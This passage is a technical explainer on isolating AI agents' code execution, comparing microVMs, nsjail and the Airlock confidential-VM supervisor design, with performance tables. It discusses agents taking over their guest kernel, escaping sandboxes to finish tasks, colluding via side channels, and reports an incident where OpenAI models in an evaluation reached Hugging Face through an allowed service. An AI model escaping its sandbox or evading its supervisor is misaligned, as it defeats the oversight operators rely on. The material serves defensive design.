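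*Tracekit Box* gives Firecracker's boot time as the low hundreds of milliseconds. If each boot takes 200 milliseconds, running 100 tool calls in separate microVMs would add 20 seconds of startup time. Ordinary Linux programs run well because the guest has a real Linux kernel, but the developer has to supply and update that kernel. The host also needs hardware virtualization, which may be slow or unavailable on a rented server that is itself a virtual machine.

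Booting accounts for only part of the startup delay. *Readie* (2026) attributes long startup times to loading packages and datasets. It prepares snapshots, which are saved copies of a sandbox's memory with the likely packages already loaded, and learns which package combinations to keep ready. In tests on 15,000 scripts, this reduced both startup and total time. Readie provides only container-level isolation, however, so its sandboxes still share a kernel.

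### Airlock

Airlock, published in November 2026, assumes that an agent may take over its virtual machine's kernel and that the host may be hostile too. It puts the agent in one confidential virtual machine and the supervisor in another. The processor and its firmware keep even the host from reading or changing the memory of a confidential virtual machine.

The agent's machine has only two ways to exchange data with the outside, a socket device and a file-system device. The supervisor's machine operates both. It checks each request against the user's policy, adds real credentials to approved requests and keeps the record. An agent with full control of its own kernel would still have to send requests through these devices.

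The agent would need a flaw in the supervisor's machine, or in the firmware or processor, to defeat the policy. *Airlock* copies its log to an external append-only service, so entries already copied would survive even a takeover of the supervisor. The design doesn't prevent misuse of services that the policy allows, and an agent that colluded with the host could still pass it information through side channels.

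The researchers ran 12 agent tasks, six times each, with and without the second virtual machine:

| | Both in one virtual machine | Airlock | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | 7% |
| Local work only | 15.5 s | 20.7 s | 33% |

Users would mainly notice the first figure, because the agents spent most of their time waiting for the model. Turning on the external log raised the average to 95.0 seconds, 11% more than with a single virtual machine. Most of the extra time came from holding each new encrypted web connection for about a quarter of a second until the log had recorded it. These figures exclude the overhead of using a virtual machine, because the comparison system already ran in one.

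Airlock ran unmodified agent software, but it needs changes to the firmware and the kernels of both virtual machines. No commercial processor had the necessary Arm features when the researchers ran their tests, so they used a small development board that imitated those features. They expect processors with the actual features to be faster. The results are evidence that the design can work with reasonable overhead, but developers can't yet use it to protect production systems.

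### When a light sandbox is enough

The argument for light sandboxes depends on calls being short and frequent. Wang and Zheng consider containers and microVMs disproportionate for a Python call that takes 50 milliseconds. If a microVM takes 200 milliseconds to boot, startup accounts for 80% of the wait. This argument supports Sandlock, which adds about 5 milliseconds, more strongly than nsjail. sysdesign-wiki estimates tens to low hundreds of milliseconds for launchers such as nsjail, which overlaps with Firecracker's boot time. nsjail's clearer advantages are that it needs no hardware virtualization and there is no second kernel to maintain.

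*Sandboxing and Workload Isolation* also favors nsjail as a first step for code that isn't hostile, even though its publisher, Fly.io, uses Firecracker for its customers' programs. It advises developers to restrict access to their internal network before spending time on a tighter filter. The incident at OpenAI supports this advice because the agents reached Hugging Face through an allowed package service.

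The argument for a separate kernel is strongest when one machine runs code for many customers, because a single kernel flaw could expose all of them and an attacker can sign up as a customer. Marchand and colleagues go further and advise agent developers to treat ordinary Docker isolation as insufficient by default.

Both sides largely agree about customers' code but disagree more about one person's coding agent, where the answer depends on whether a model counts as a hostile programmer. Before models could exploit kernel flaws, the main danger on a personal machine was a mistake or a simple theft, and a process sandbox handles both well. Now a prompt injection could direct a model with expert skills, or the model could try to escape the sandbox to finish its task. Dinaburg recommends treating such agents like skilled, persistent human attackers.

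nsjail is a reasonable choice for `run_python` on an analyst's own computer if the kernel is up to date, because the script can use only 46 system calls and runs for at most 30 seconds. A coding agent that runs for hours, can use most system calls, and has a model that is good at finding flaws should have its own kernel.

### nsjail inside a microVM

A developer doesn't have to choose between the two. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, as Marchand and colleagues report, recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges. nsjail can do the container's job:

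```
host             supervisor, token, record, sending code
  microVM        own kernel, copies of one analyst's files
    nsjail       one call: Python, read-only data.csv, 46 system calls
```

nsjail separates each call from the next and hides the rest of the guest's files. The microVM protects the host if a script defeats the guest's kernel. nsjail also makes the microVM harder to attack, because a script in the jail can't operate the virtual devices directly. It would first have to take over the guest's kernel using the few system calls it has.

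The supervisor has to stay outside the microVM, because if it ran in the guest, a flaw in the guest's kernel would expose the token and the record. *Tracekit Box* uses Firecracker's vsock device, a direct channel between host and guest, so that the host can limit which connections are available to the guest. For the sales tool, one channel could carry the code and the input file in, and the totals and any error text out.

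This arrangement also reduces the boot time per call. If an analyst's session makes 100 calls in one microVM, a 200-millisecond boot adds an average of 2 milliseconds to each call, on top of the time nsjail takes to start for each one.

ExploitGym, the evaluation OpenAI's models were running in before they reached Hugging Face, uses the same two layers for its Linux kernel tasks. *ExploitGym* (2026) describes running the agent's process under nsjail in a virtual machine, with a secret on a separate virtual disk as the target. A process that is root only inside a user namespace can't open that disk, so the agent has to gain real privileges in the guest. Some tasks block new user namespaces because they give the agent more kernel code to attack, while others allow them. A developer using this arrangement for defense should block new user namespaces once the jail is running.

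The supervisor should delete the microVM at the end of each session and never share one between customers. Otherwise, an attacker who took over the guest's kernel could read the next analyst's files or alter the results of later calls, even without reaching the host.
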